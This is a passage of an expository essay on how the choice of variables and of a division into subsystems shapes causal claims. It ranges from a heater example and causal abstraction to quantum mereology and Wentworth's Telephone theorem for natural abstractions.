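Apart from the dial's influence on its own future, there is one arrow, A → B. Now replace the room temperature with the gap G = B − A. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

A[t] = A[t−1]
G[t] = e

There is no longer an arrow between the dial and the gap. If you turn the dial while holding the gap fixed, the gap afterwards is still e. If you warm the air to change the gap while holding the dial fixed, the dial doesn't move and the gap is back to e one tick later.

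Finally, describe the room by the gap and the sum S = A + B. Since A is (S − G)/2, the equations become

S[t] = S[t−1] − G[t−1] + e
G[t] = e

There is now an arrow from G to S, because changing the gap changes the sum one tick later. With the dial at 20 and the room at 21, the sum is 41 and the gap is 1. Turning the dial down to 19 and warming the room to 22 raises the gap to 3 and leaves the sum at 41. One tick later the room has cooled to 20, so the sum is 39.

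All three descriptions translate into one another and always predict the same readings, but they differ over which action counts as changing one variable alone. Raising the gap between the air temperature and the dial setting means warming only the air if the other variable is the dial setting, but warming the air while turning the dial down if the other variable is their sum.

The general rule for linear systems is short. Put the variables in a column x and the influences between them in a matrix W, so that x[t] = W x[t−1] + c. If you switch to new variables y = Mx, where M is an invertible matrix, then

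y[t] = (M W M⁻¹) y[t−1] + M c

The arrows between different variables are the matrix's non-zero off-diagonal entries, and a suitable M can create or remove them. M does not change the eigenvalues, which govern how fast disturbances die away. In the heater example, they are 1 and 0 under all three descriptions.

### Correlation without a cause

Spirtes examines how redescribing a system affects the standard assumptions of causal inference. He starts with two stationary particles whose positions, P1 and P2, are independent and each have variance 1. He then replaces the positions with C = 2P1 + P2 and D = P1 + 2P2. Each new variable has variance 5 and their covariance is 4, so their correlation is 0.8. Yet setting either variable never affects the other later. There is no hidden common cause either, because the positions don't cause C and D, which are just another description of the same facts.

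This violates the causal Markov assumption, on which most methods for finding causes in data rely. In its weak form, the assumption requires variables with no causal connection to be independent. Spirtes can restore a version of it by counting redescription as another source of correlation, but then the correlation between two variables no longer tells you whether they are causally related. The problem is severe for linear systems with Gaussian noise, because infinitely many sets of variables satisfy the original assumption.

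His second example begins with a single arrow, A → B, where B settles at 3A plus a disturbance. If the same system is described by the variables 2A + B and A + 2B, its equilibrium equations give a graph with arrows in both directions and correlated disturbances. At the time, he knew of no discovery method proven reliable for graphs with both features. A search that would easily find the arrow in the first description could therefore fail in the second.

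Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends the result to linear structural equation models in general, which social scientists use widely. The title refers to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word "grue", which applies to things examined before some date if they are green and to other things if they are blue. Eberhardt concludes from Spirtes's work that there seems to be no "correct" set of causal variables. In the models he treats, random disturbances stay constant while the system settles. He doesn't know whether the same holds if new disturbances arrive at every step, as they do in many models of economic data.

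### Locality and simplicity as tie-breakers

Locality is a natural way to rule out C and D. Suppose both particles are at 1, so that C and D are both 3. To set C to 0 and leave D at 3, you have to move the first particle to −1 and the second to 2 at the same instant, and how far you move each one depends on where the other is. Since the particles are in different places, a device that did this reliably would have to send signals faster than light. By contrast, you can set either particle's position without knowing the other's.

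Spirtes grants that this might make the positions the right variables for this system, but he denies that it helps with most causal research, for two reasons. First, a prediction about what happens when C changes alone remains true if the change happens by accident, so it doesn't matter whether anybody could reliably produce it. This is correct, but a prediction that applies only to coincidences is of little use for choosing variables. His second reason is stronger. Economists study gross domestic product and inflation, and psychologists study intelligence and authoritarian attitudes. These aren't properties of separate regions of space, so locality gives no reason to prefer them to their mixtures.

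Spirtes also imagines a drug that changes total cholesterol but leaves the difference between LDL and HDL alone. In the toy model, where only the difference matters, raising the total with this drug has no effect on risk. If this were the only drug available, it would be better to describe patients by total and difference. If the only drug acted on LDL alone, LDL and HDL would be the better pair. The better choice of variables therefore depends on how the available drugs work in the body, but also on which drugs are available, which is not a fact about the body.

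Eberhardt also considers a preference for simpler causal systems, but this tends to pick descriptions in which nothing is connected. The simplest of the heater's three graphs contains the dial and the gap with no arrow between them, so it leaves out what you'd most like to know about a heater, that turning the dial warms the room. Many linear systems have such a description, because a change of variables can make their matrices diagonal, and the graph of a diagonal matrix has no arrows between different variables. Turning the axes likewise removed all the shared information between the two weather stations' readings.

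### Criteria for good variables

The philosopher James Woodward defends a theory on which X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. Eberhardt quotes his definition of a *direct* cause, which applies only "with respect to some variable set V". X is a direct cause of Y in that set if an intervention on X would change Y while other interventions hold everything else in V fixed. For example, a light switch is a direct cause of the light if V contains only the switch and the bulb, but an indirect cause if V also contains the current in the wire.

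That kind of relativity is harmless, since the switch is still a cause. Woodward removes it by counting X as a cause of Y, without qualification, if X contributes to Y on some list of variables. But this works only if grue-like lists are excluded. Otherwise the gap between room and dial would count as a cause of their sum, because it contributes to the sum on one such list. So the theory needs a standard for good variables, and Woodward has proposed several criteria.

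One criterion is that a variable should have *well-defined interventions*, which total cholesterol lacks. Another is *independent settability*, which requires that you can give each variable any of its values whatever values the others have. LDL, HDL and the total can't all be on the list, because any two fix the third. Casini et al. (2021) show that including total cholesterol can lead to wrong causal conclusions. For example, once you know the total and LDL, you learn nothing more about the patient's risk from HDL. A search that deletes the link between two variables whenever they are independent given other variables may then delete the link from a real cause.

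*Specificity* favours variables with a few particular effects over variables with small effects on many things. *Stability* favours variables whose effects persist when background conditions change. A link between a diet and heart disease that holds in one town and reverses in the next is unstable, which often indicates that the diet variable mixes several things.

These criteria help rule out total cholesterol as a variable, but independent settability doesn't rule out the grue-like variables. The heater and the room can have any combination of sum and gap, and you can set each one while holding the other fixed. Specificity even favours the dial and the gap, which don't affect each other.

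Some of the criteria concern the system, and others involve the researcher. Whether all ways of raising LDL have the same effect on the heart is a fact about human bodies, but it becomes a test of the variable only once someone asks about the heart. Dong emphasizes that interventions on total cholesterol might be well-defined for some other health outcome. For an intervention to be well-defined, Dong requires that the effect must be determinate under interventions that we can at least conceive, and that researchers must be able to identify it "given the resources we have". The first requirement concerns the system once you have chosen the effect, but the second refers to the researchers. Independent settability concerns the system and the list of variables, although you also have to say which actions count. Stability concerns the system over a range of conditions, which somebody has to specify.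 Rice, in *A model based approach to the problem of variable choice*, gives the modeller the largest role, and justifies choices of variables by the limits of the available measurements, data and modelling techniques.

Woodward denies that any of this makes causal claims a matter of taste. He has broad goals in mind, such as explanation as opposed to prediction, and once you adopt one, the system determines which variables serve it. He also argues that even human limits on manipulation have physical explanations. People can measure and control pressure, for example, because it holds steady over the times and distances at which they act. These arguments are a good answer to the claim that variable choice is arbitrary, but they don't give a single list of variables for a system, since two researchers who both want causal explanations may want to explain different effects.

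The criteria are also hard to apply to many variables that people care about. *Nomadic concepts, variable choice, and the social sciences* (Greene, 2020) argues this for social science in general. Obesity is a much-disputed case. The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued that its effect on mortality is ill-defined, because diet, exercise and surgery can all change a person's weight but have different consequences. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* rejects this inference and takes the causal question to be about holding obesity constant, by whatever means. On that reading, obesity could be a cause even if no available treatment isolates it. But we still have to specify what else stays the same when obesity changes, which was the difficulty with the two switches.

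### What the world settles once the list is fixed

Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) argue in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* that once a modeller has picked the variables, the world determines which equations correctly describe the effects of interventions. They consider the choice of variables subjective, and say that in general no set has to be objectively right. They credit earlier work by Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl with the observation that this choice affects verdicts about causes and is to some extent subjective.

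*Actual causation* concerns what caused a particular event. After a serious car crash, a traffic engineer may blame the road design, a sociologist the pub nearby and a psychologist the driver's recent break-up. Each can build a model with suitable variables, and all the models can be correct about what would have happened if things had been different.

Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and smashes it, though Billy's would have done so otherwise. If the model has only three variables, for the two throws and the smashed bottle, its equation is that the bottle smashes if either of them throws. The same equation describes a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have started. Halpern and Pearl's definition counts both the lightning and the match as causes, so it counts Billy's throw as a cause too. If the model also has variables for which rock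 hits the bottle, only Suzy's throw is a cause. Both models are accurate, but the smaller one leaves out whose rock hit the bottle.

Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that judgments of actual causation are partly subjective, but that causation itself isn't wholly subjective. They also insist that some models are better than others. For example, a lawyer who blames a crash on faulty brakes has to defend the choice of variables, and the other side needs to know what counts as a legitimate objection to it.

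### Testing a macrovariable from below

Total cholesterol fails because different ways of setting it have different effects. Paul Rubenstein and colleagues turned this into a formal condition in 2017, which the post *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* explains in plain terms. It compares a detailed causal model X with a coarser one, Y. A function τ (tau) turns each state of X into a state of Y, and a function ω (omega) turns each allowed intervention on X into an intervention on Y. The coarse model is an *exact transformation* of the detailed one if

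τ(P_X | do(i)) = P_Y | do(ω(i)), for every allowed intervention i

Here do(i) means carrying out intervention i, and P is the resulting probability distribution. On the left, you intervene on the detailed system and then summarize the result. On the right, you translate the intervention first and carry it out in the coarse model. If both routes always lead to the same distribution, mathematicians say that the diagram commutes. ω must also match every intervention on the coarse model to at least one on the detailed model, so that you can carry it out. And if one detailed intervention does everything that another does and more, the same must be true of their coarse versions.

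In the toy model, setting LDL to 120 and HDL to 50 gives a risk score of 70, while setting both to 85 gives a score of 0. The coarse model represents both interventions as "set the total to 170", and one intervention can't give two different scores, so the diagram doesn't commute. If the disease depended only on the total, both interventions would have the same effect and total cholesterol would pass this test.

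The heater is a less trivial case that passes. The detailed model contains the dial and the room at every tick, and the coarse one contains only their settled values, with the equation B = A + e. The allowed interventions hold the dial, the room or both constant throughout. If you hold the dial at 22, the room settles at 23 in the detailed model, and the coarse equation also gives 23. If you hold the room at 18, the dial doesn't move in either model. Rubenstein and colleagues prove a result of this kind for linear processes that settle down. When the variables influence each other, the coarse model can contain a loop even though every arrow in the detailed model runs from past to future.

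The room passes only because the allowed interventions are restricted. If someone could heat it to 25 on even ticks and cool it to 18 on odd ones, it would never settle, and τ would be undefined. Temperature in a gas depends on a similar restriction. Whether you heat a box of helium with a flame or a paddle, the pressure is the same once the gas has settled at a given temperature. But if you could set every atom's velocity, you could make them all fly straight left or right with the same average energy as before. For a moment, the pressure on the left and right walls would be three times its usual value, and the pressure on the other walls would be zero. So average kinetic energy has a consistent effect on pressure for people who heat gases with ordinary equipment and wait a few nanoseconds, but not for someone who can steer atoms.

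The test therefore needs a detailed model that you already trust and a list of allowed interventions. For the trusted model, the post relies on a chain of models that ends in physics, or in computation for a computer program. That is reasonable, but physics doesn't determine which variables to use. You can describe the heater by its sum and gap at every level of detail, and then "turn the dial to 20" no longer sets either variable to a fixed value, because both depend on how warm the room is.

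Sander Beckers and Halpern objected that an exact transformation needn't be any simpler than the original, so it doesn't capture abstraction. They proposed a series of stricter definitions. In one, the map between states determines which interventions correspond, so nobody can choose ω separately to make the test succeed. The strictest covers every possible intervention on the coarse variables, which removes the choice of which ones to include. But average kinetic energy then fails as a cause of pressure, because steering the atoms can produce the same average energy with a different pressure. Counting it as a cause would mean tolerating rare failures, which requires specifying how likely each way of setting the energy is.

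The choice of τ, the map between levels, matters as much. In 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any function, then under fairly mild assumptions any neural network matches any algorithm. They also found a perfect match between an algorithm for a simple language task and a network with random weights that couldn't do the task. When a layer of the network still encodes the whole input, the map itself can compute the algorithm's variables. So the commuting condition is informative only with a separate restriction on the map, such as requiring it to be linear.

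### Starting from a list of possibilities

Causal graphs work poorly when some variables are functions of others, as total cholesterol is. Scott Garrabrant and several colleagues developed an alternative called factored space models, which write the set of all possible states as a product of independent factors. For two coin flips, each state is a pair of results, and each flip is a factor. Any function of the state, however coarse, is a variable, so micro and macro variables can appear together.

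The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Two variables are *structurally independent* if their histories have no factor in common. The main theorem is that this holds exactly when the variables are independent under every probability distribution that makes the factors independent. One variable comes before another if the first variable's history is part of the second's, which gives an order of events without anyone drawing arrows.

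Suppose the factors are two coins, and let C record whether they differ. The history of C contains both coins, and the history of the second coin contains only that coin, so the second coin comes before C. If both coins are fair, C and the second coin happen to be statistically independent. But their histories overlap, and C depends on the second coin if the first coin is biased.

The same four outcomes have other factorizations. You could take the first coin and C as the factors, since together they also pick out one outcome. The second coin is then a function of both factors, so C comes before it. The choice of factors changes the order of events here, much as the choice of variables changes the meaning of an intervention in Spirtes's pair of switches.

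Probabilities can sometimes distinguish between the factorizations. If two independent coins land heads 60 and 70 per cent of the time, then C, which records whether they differ, depends on each of them. The coins differ 30 per cent of the time when the first lands heads and 70 per cent of the time when it lands tails. Only the original factorization, into the two coins, then has independent factors. With two fair coins, all three factorizations have independent factors, and with normally distributed variables infinitely many do.

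Factored space models therefore remove the need to choose which level of description goes into the graph. You still have to choose a factorization, which is a way of splitting the system into independent parts. If the probabilities are uneven enough, you can infer the factorization from data, provided you already have the set of possible states and a reason to think that the system's basic parts are independent of each other.

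## Whether the dynamics divides a system into parts

Factored space models leave open where a system's basic parts come from, and physics is the obvious place to look. Wentworth's argument from locality takes space as given and requires only that we not mix distant regions. A more ambitious answer is that the equations of motion already show how to divide the system. A row of masses on springs is a good test, because its equations suggest two different ways to divide it.

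### Masses on springs

In a row of 99 one-gram masses, a spring of stiffness 1,000 newtons per metre connects each pair of neighbours and each end mass to a wall. Let x_n be the displacement of mass n from its resting place. The force on each mass depends only on its own displacement and those of its neighbours. If you tap the first mass, a pulse travels down the row at about one mass per millisecond, and mass 50 barely moves before the pulse arrives.

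The displacements also share information in a spatial pattern. If the row jiggles at a known temperature, masses 50 and 51 share about 2.3 bits, masses 50 and 75 share 0.29 bits, and masses 50 and 99 share 0.007 bits. Mass 50 is a Markov blanket between the two halves of the row.

The same motion has another description, in terms of normal modes. A normal mode is a pattern of motion in which every mass swings at the same frequency. Any motion of this row is a sum of 99 such patterns,

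x_n = Σ_j q_j sin(π j n / 100)

where q_j is the amount of mode j present at that moment. If you substitute this into the equations of motion, you get

d²q_j/dt² = −ω_j² q_j, for every j

The masses and springs fix the frequencies ω_j, which here range from 5 to 318 oscillations a second. The equation for each mode contains no other mode, so if you start one, it oscillates forever while the other 98 stay still. At a known temperature, the modes share no information. Their causal graph has 99 unconnected pieces, so mode 3 is no nearer to mode 4 than to mode 90.

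If the parts of a system are whatever evolves independently, then the parts of this row are its modes, each of which extends along the whole row.

Real springs aren't ideal, though. Suppose each spring also exerts a small force proportional to the cube of its stretch. Each mass still interacts only with its two neighbours, and mass 50 is still an exact Markov blanket however strong the new force is. In the mode description, the cube produces products of three modes, and each product drives the modes whose numbers are sums or differences of those three. If modes 10 and 40 are moving, the new force immediately starts modes 20, 60, 70 and 90, among others (20 is 40 − 10 − 10, and 90 is 40 + 40 + 10). The equation for a single mode now contains several thousand such products, and no ordering of the modes would make each one interact only with its neighbours.

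This favours the defender of natural summaries, because the modes were independent only when the springs were perfectly linear, whereas the position description stays local with or without the extra force. But the extra force may be very weak. If the row vibrates gently, its modes hardly affect one another for a long time, while neighbouring masses always push hard on each other. Physicists calculate how much heat a cold crystal holds by treating its modes as independent, because they very nearly are. Each mass therefore interacts with far fewer others than each mode does, but the interactions between modes are far weaker, and the equations don't determine which of these matters more.

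The defender can also appeal to the row's surroundings. A finger or an air molecule usually hits one mass or a few neighbouring ones, which disturbs few positions but many modes. That is a good reason to describe a row on a table by positions. But it relies on fingers and air molecules already having places, and it can't apply to the whole universe, which has no surroundings. Some physicists have studied that harder case in quantum mechanics.

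### Subsystems in quantum mechanics

In quantum mechanics, the complete state of a system is a vector in an abstract space called the system's Hilbert space. This space has as many dimensions as the system has perfectly distinguishable states: two for a qubit, the simplest quantum system, and four for a pair of qubits. The Hamiltonian is the operator that generates the dynamics, and its possible values are the system's energies.

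A *tensor product structure* is a rule for treating a large state space as a combination of smaller ones, one for each subsystem. It is the quantum version of a cut. For two qubits, the four basic states are 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the usual structure treats the first digit as one qubit and the second digit as the other. You could instead describe each state by its first digit and by whether the two digits differ, which also divides the space into two qubits and loses no information.

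Whether two parts are entangled, meaning that neither has a definite state of its own, depends on how the system is divided. In an equal combination of 00 and 11, the two digits are as entangled as two qubits can be. If the parts are instead the first digit and the difference between the digits, the difference is definitely 0 and the first digit is in an equal combination of 0 and 1, so the parts are not entangled. The weather stations lost their shared information in the same way when their axes turned.

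In *Quantum Mereology*, Carroll and Singh (2020) point out that a four-dimensional space with a Hamiltonian can be divided into two qubits in infinitely many ways. (Mereology is the study of parts and wholes.) Specifying one division into ten qubits takes more than a million numbers.

Paolo Zanardi, Daniel Lidar and Seth Lloyd proposed in 2004 that the available measurements determine the subsystems. *Locality from the Spectrum* (Cotler, Penington and Ranard, 2017) gives the exact version. Each part gets a group of observables, the quantities one could measure. Measuring an observable in one group must not disturb those in another, the groups must share only constants, and together they must generate every observable. Each choice of groups that meets these conditions corresponds to exactly one tensor product structure.

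The hydrogen atom shows why this is attractive. In an atom at its lowest energy, the electron and proton are entangled, because their positions are strongly correlated. The centre of mass and the separation need not be entangled. Measuring the light that the atom emits gives information about the separation, and deflecting a beam of atoms gives information about the centre of mass, so these two are the natural parts for such experiments. An experimenter who strips off the electron and handles it on its own has a reason to use the electron and proton as the parts instead.

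*On the tensorial structure of general covariant quantum systems* (2023) attributes a system's division into parts to the observables that are "actually experimentally accessible". Taken literally, this makes the parts observer-dependent, since a laboratory with new instruments could divide the same system differently. One reply is that the laws of physics limit which instruments anyone could build. In *3D-Space and the preferred basis cannot uniquely emerge from the quantum structure* (2021), the physicist Ovidiu Cristinel Stoica accepts that the Hamiltonian gives hints about which measurements are possible but denies that these hints determine a single division.

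### Recovering the parts from the energies

A Hamiltonian can be written as a large table of numbers, but the numbers depend on what the rows and columns stand for. Only the list of energies, called the spectrum, stays the same however the table is written. Cotler and colleagues ask whether the spectrum is enough to find a division into subsystems in which the Hamiltonian is *k-local*, meaning that it is a sum of terms that each involve at most k subsystems. Ordinary forces between particles are 2-local, because they act between pairs.

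Most Hamiltonians have no local division into parts. Ten qubits have 1,024 energies, but a 2-local Hamiltonian on ten qubits has only 436 adjustable numbers, so it can't produce most lists of 1,024 energies. When a local division exists, Cotler and colleagues argue that it is almost always the only one.

The claim applies only to systems with a finite number of subsystems, each with a finite number of states. Two divisions count as the same if the Hamiltonian looks the same in both, apart from relabelling the states within each part, reordering the parts, or taking a kind of mirror image. The theorem shows only that if a class of local Hamiltonians contains one example with a unique local division, then almost all Hamiltonians in that class have a unique one.

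They searched for examples by computer. For 2-local Hamiltonians on ten qubits, the search supports only the weaker conclusion that almost all of them have finitely many local divisions. For rows of six qubits in which every neighbouring pair interacts in the same way, they ran 1,000 random trials, and each search led back to the original Hamiltonian or an equivalent one. This is good evidence for short rows, but they say that extending it to larger systems is speculative.

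One known exception is the Ising model, a row of small magnets that each interact with their neighbours and with an outside field. You can also describe it with new magnets, each representing whether two neighbouring old magnets point the same way. The Hamiltonian then has the same form, except that the strengths of the interaction and the field are swapped and there are some extra terms at the ends. Both descriptions are local, even though a single magnet in one can be spread over many magnets in the other. Cotler and colleagues also give a classical case, in which four particles on a line that interact only on contact are equally well described as two particles on a plane that interact at a distance.

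The row of springs is a worse case if the springs between neighbours differ and each mass has its own spring to a fixed frame. A row of 99 masses then has 197 stiffnesses but only 99 frequencies, so infinitely many different rows have the same frequencies. By contrast, the quantum result is plausible because the number of energies doubles with each added qubit, while the number of pairs that could interact grows much more slowly.

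Even where the division is unique, the parts may not correspond to locations in space. *On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory* (Soulas, Franzmann and Di Biagio, 2025) considers adding to the Ising row an interaction between each magnet and the one 1,000 places away. The Hamiltonian is still 2-local, but it is no longer local in space. The electric force between charges is also 2-local, and its range is infinite. Conversely, a theory in which many fields interact at the same point is local in space but not 2-local.

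They also cite a result that most Hamiltonians are *approximately* 2-local under some division. This weakens the argument from locality, because a property that nearly every Hamiltonian has can't distinguish our world. Cotler and colleagues leave open whether approximately local divisions are unique too. *Quantum mereology and subsystems from the spectrum* (2024) continues this approach and describes a way to count the elementary subsystems from the energies. It addresses the narrower question of whether a given spectrum and a given division are compatible.

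### Choosing the split that behaves classically

Carroll and Singh instead look for a division into a system and its environment under which the system behaves almost classically. The system must have *pointer states*, such as definite positions of a needle, that stay nearly unentangled with the environment and follow predictable paths without spreading out much. For each candidate division, their procedure starts from a localized, unentangled state and calculates how fast the entanglement and the spread grow, each measured as an entropy. It then picks the division for which the larger of the two is smallest.

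Most Hamiltonians allow no division of a system into near-classical parts. Under a typical Hamiltonian, the system would soon be maximally entangled with its environment, and Schrödinger's cat would split into an astronomical number of versions, whereas a near-classical cat splits into roughly two. Whether a particular Hamiltonian allows near-classical parts is a fact about that Hamiltonian.

But the division also depends on choices. Carroll and Singh look for the most "useful" division, which they interpret as meaning near-classical behaviour. They also fix the sizes of the system and the environment beforehand, though they think the method could be extended to choose them. And more than one division may pass the test for the same Hamiltonian. In *A Search for Classical Subsystems in Quantum Worlds* (2024), Adil, Rudolph and colleagues fix a Hamiltonian and look for potentially several divisions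 with near-classical parts. *Why the Hamilton operator alone is not enough* (2009) had already constructed a family of physically reasonable divisions for a single Hamiltonian with only two position variables.

Slow growth of entanglement isn't a sufficient standard. Federico Piazza conjectured in *Glimmers of a pre-geometric perspective* that the division into localized parts is the one in which unentangled states become entangled most slowly. The ideal springs are a problem for the conjecture as he worded it. In their quantum version the modes still don't interact, so unentangled modes stay unentangled, while the masses soon become entangled. Entanglement therefore grows most slowly in the division into modes, which are not localized. More generally, *Symmetry, Structure, and Emergent Subsystems* (2018) notes that an interacting system may have other divisions in which entanglement never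 changes. Carroll and Singh avoid such cases by concentrating on systems that interact strongly with their environments, but that is a further condition.

### Why a recipe can't give a single useful answer

Stoica argues that no recipe of this kind can succeed, whichever standard it uses. He relies on the symmetries of the Hamiltonian, the transformations that leave it unchanged. Under any standard that uses only the Hamiltonian, a division and its transformed version must score equally. Time evolution is always one of these symmetries.

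Suppose two atoms are unentangled at noon, then collide, and are entangled by one o'clock. Applying the same hour of time evolution to the division into atoms gives a new division, whose parts are mixtures of the original atoms. The Hamiltonian has exactly the same form for these parts as for the atoms, but the state at one o'clock is entangled under the original division and unentangled under the new one.

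In *Does the Hamiltonian determine the tensor product structure and the 3d space?*, Stoica (2024) concludes that if a method based on the Hamiltonian gives one division of a system into parts, it gives infinitely many. If there were only one, time evolution would have to leave it unchanged, and its parts could never become entangled. Counting symmetries leads to the same conclusion. For ten qubits, describing the symmetries of a Hamiltonian takes at least 1,024 continuous parameters, while describing those of a division takes only 31, so most symmetries of the Hamiltonian change the division.

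Cotler and colleagues already treated these divisions as equivalent, so the two results are compatible. Soulas and colleagues distinguish absolute uniqueness, where there is only one division, from relational uniqueness, where all acceptable divisions stand in the same relation to the Hamiltonian. They say many readers have mistaken Cotler's result, which is relational, for an absolute one.

Equivalent divisions are interchangeable until you ask about a particular state. Soulas (2025), in slides for a talk with the same title as the joint paper, gives the example of a 2018 proposal by ChunJun Cao and Carroll to build space out of the mutual information between parts. The amount of mutual information depends on which of the equivalent divisions you use.

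Soulas and colleagues think that the relational sense is the right one for physics, and they claim that a Hamiltonian and a state together can determine a unique division. They require that no two energies are equal and that the state overlaps every energy eigenstate. Applying a suitable combination of powers of the Hamiltonian to the state can then produce any other vector, so each vector gets a label that doesn't depend on a choice of coordinates. If you specify how entangled each part should be for each labelled vector, at most one division fits, because the unentangled vectors are enough to determine the division.

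Stoica (2026), in *Comment on "On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory"*, accepts the mathematics but objects to the list. The list contains infinitely many numbers that must agree with one another, and almost all such lists match no division of the system into parts. Nobody knows a general way to write a consistent list, though you can always get one by starting from the division you want. He compares doing that to setting the electron's mass by hand and then claiming that it emerged.

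His other objection is that the state at one o'clock has the same relation to the Hamiltonian as the state at noon. If you use the same list at both times, you get the atoms at noon and the carried-along mixtures at one, and the entanglement between the parts never changes, although experiments show that it does. To avoid this, you would have to put the division in by hand, either by altering the list from moment to moment in exactly the right way or by using it once and keeping the resulting division for ever. Stoica (2026), in *No change in Hilbert space fundamentalism*, extends the objection to every kind of change we observe. Hilbert space fundamentalism is the view that a Hamiltonian and a state vector are all there is, and that space, particles and everything else follow from them.

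Stoica seems right that the new construction doesn't derive the parts from anything simpler. Taking the relational view, on which change only means change relative to a clock inside the world, wouldn't help, because the clock is a subsystem and you would need to divide the world into parts before you could find it.

### Locality as a fact or as a criterion

None of this refutes Wentworth, who never claimed to derive places from a list of energies. Ordinary quantum theory doesn't derive them either. Besides the Hamiltonian and the state, it specifies which operators represent the positions of particles or the fields in a region. If that information doesn't follow from the rest of the theory, it may simply be another fact about the world. Similarly, an electron's charge doesn't follow from its mass, but that doesn't mean physicists chose it.

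Some physicists treat locality this way. Jess Riedel, who works on defining the branches of the quantum state exactly, compared his problem with Wentworth's in a reply to Chan, Lang and Jenner. After a measurement, the state is a sum of terms, called branches, that no longer affect each other in practice, such as one in which a needle points left and one in which it points right. But you can write any vector as a sum in infinitely many ways, so a definition has to explain why these terms are special. Riedel looks for variables recorded in many separate regions, an idea he takes from research on quantum Darwinism.

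"Separate regions" already implies a division of space, as Riedel says. He and several others ground the preferred variables in spatial locality, which he considers about as fundamental as any constraint in physics. They want the branches to stay the same under any change of variables within each patch of space, but they don't require this for changes that mix patches. Wentworth draws the same line between harmless and harmful changes of variables. This agreement gives him some support, since researchers working on a different problem needed the same restriction. But both groups assume the restriction, so their agreement is not independent evidence that locality follows from anything deeper.

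If, like Carroll and Singh, you hold that only the Hamiltonian and the state are fundamental, then locality is a criterion for picking one description from many, and it needs justifying. Cotler and colleagues accept that on this view all divisions into parts are equally valid to begin with, and ask why our experience favours the division into places. Their tentative answer is that localized observers can exist only where interactions are local. Under a randomly chosen division, anything that started out confined to a few parts would quickly spread over all of them, so an observer made of those parts wouldn't last. They add that local interactions may not be enough, because strong and chaotic ones could also entangle an observer with everything nearby.

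If this is right, the division into places depends on observers, but not on their sensors, goals or preferred descriptions. Any observers who last long enough to form concepts would have to be localized in some local division, and if there is only one, they would all share it. They could disagree only if there were a second local division, as in the Ising row, that could also support observers. The AdS/CFT correspondence, a much-studied case of roughly this kind, appears to match a theory with gravity in one space to a theory without gravity on that space's boundary. Cotler and colleagues doubt that it meets their strict definition of two local descriptions of one system. They speculate that the boundary theory may be too chaotic to contain localized observers. If so, any observers in such a world would describe it in terms of the places in the theory with gravity.

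## What "far away" means with and without space

The natural abstraction hypothesis claims that abstractions come from information relevant at a distance. Even if physics supplies the division of the world into regions, the hypothesis leaves open how great the distance is and in which direction to measure it. Some systems, such as social networks, have no useful layout in space, so somebody has to decide what "near" means before the hypothesis can apply to them.

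### The Telephone theorem

Wentworth's post *The Telephone Theorem* takes its name from the game in which players whisper a message down a line. In place of the players, he has the nested Markov blankets described earlier, labelled M_0, M_1, M_2 and so on. Information about M_0 can reach M_2 only through M_1, so it can only shrink along the way:

I(M_0; M_1) ≥ I(M_0; M_2) ≥ I(M_0; M_3) ≥ … ≥ 0

A quantity that never rises and can't drop below zero has to level off. Once it has, each blanket contains as much information about M_0 as the one before it. Wentworth shows that this requires some quantity that you could compute from either of two successive blankets with the same result:

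f_n(M_n) = f_{n+1}(M_{n+1}), where f_n(M_n) = P(M_0 | M_n)

Here f_n(M_n) is the probability distribution over M_0 that you would have after seeing blanket n. This distribution contains all the surviving information about M_0, and it stops changing in the limit.

Suppose the message is two fair coin flips. Every player passes on the first flip perfectly but gets the second wrong one time in ten. After one whisper, 0.53 bits of information about the second flip survive, after five 0.08 bits, and after twenty 0.0001 bits. The total information about both flips falls from two bits towards one, and the distribution approaches certainty about the first flip and even odds on the second. For a box of gas, Wentworth uses snapshots of all the molecules at successive times as the blankets. Chaos wipes out the details of the molecules' motion, while the energy, the number of molecules and the volume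 survive.

The equality need only hold in the limit. In another of his examples, you cut two pieces of string to match the length of a first piece, then two to match each of those, and so on, with a small random error in every cut. No piece exactly matches the one it copies. But if the typical error is 1 millimetre, the average length in the tenth generation, which has 1,024 pieces, differs from the average in the ninth by only about 0.03 millimetres. The averages converge to a value within about a millimetre of the original length.

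The theorem puts no limit on the size of the summary. If every player repeated the message perfectly, the summary would be the whole message. One reader of the post called the mathematics nearly tautological, since it amounts to saying that P(M_0 | M_n) is all you need from M_n to predict M_0, and that you can't go on losing information forever. That seems fair. The theorem is interesting for gases because only a few quantities survive the chaos, but that is a fact about gases that doesn't follow from the theorem.

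### Which direction, and how far

Which quantity survives depends on which blankets you choose. In the AXRP interview, Filan imagines a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. If you draw the blankets outward along the first beam, the cartoon survives. Along the second beam the heart rates survive, and in other directions neither does. Wentworth replies that one can instead look at everything that propagates in any direction and describe which region shares it. The cartoon then summarizes a cone of air, much as a gear's rotation speed summarizes the gear and not a person outside the gearbox. On this reply, the antennas determine the direction, not the observer.

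Distance is harder to define because, as Filan points out, the blankets can be packed tightly or loosely, so counting them doesn't measure how far you have gone. This doesn't matter in the limit, which stays the same if you skip every second blanket. But Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that the abstractions people care about mostly don't exist in the limit. A gear's rotation matters to someone a few feet away, but noise wipes out any trace of it long before you reach another galaxy. The trace is also lost over time, so nobody at the heat death of the universe could work out how fast the gear once turned.

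Suppose the players passing on the coin-flip message get the first flip wrong one time in 10,000 instead of never. In the limit of infinitely many players, no information about either flip survives. Yet 0.98 bits about the first flip remain after 20 players and 0.86 bits after 200, while the information about the second flip is gone. Any distance in that range gives nearly the same summary, so the choice hardly matters. The gear is similar, since its rotation can be read from across a workshop, while the jiggling of a single atom in it is lost almost at once.

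Such a plateau need not exist. If the message contained many flips, with error rates spread evenly over every scale from one in ten to one in a million, the number of surviving flips would fall steadily with distance and no distance would stand out. Chan, Lang and Jenner ask whether the world has clearly separate levels of abstraction or whether one shades into the next. The answer is a fact about each system and could differ between systems, but where there is no plateau, somebody has to choose the distance.

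### Redrawing one variable at a time

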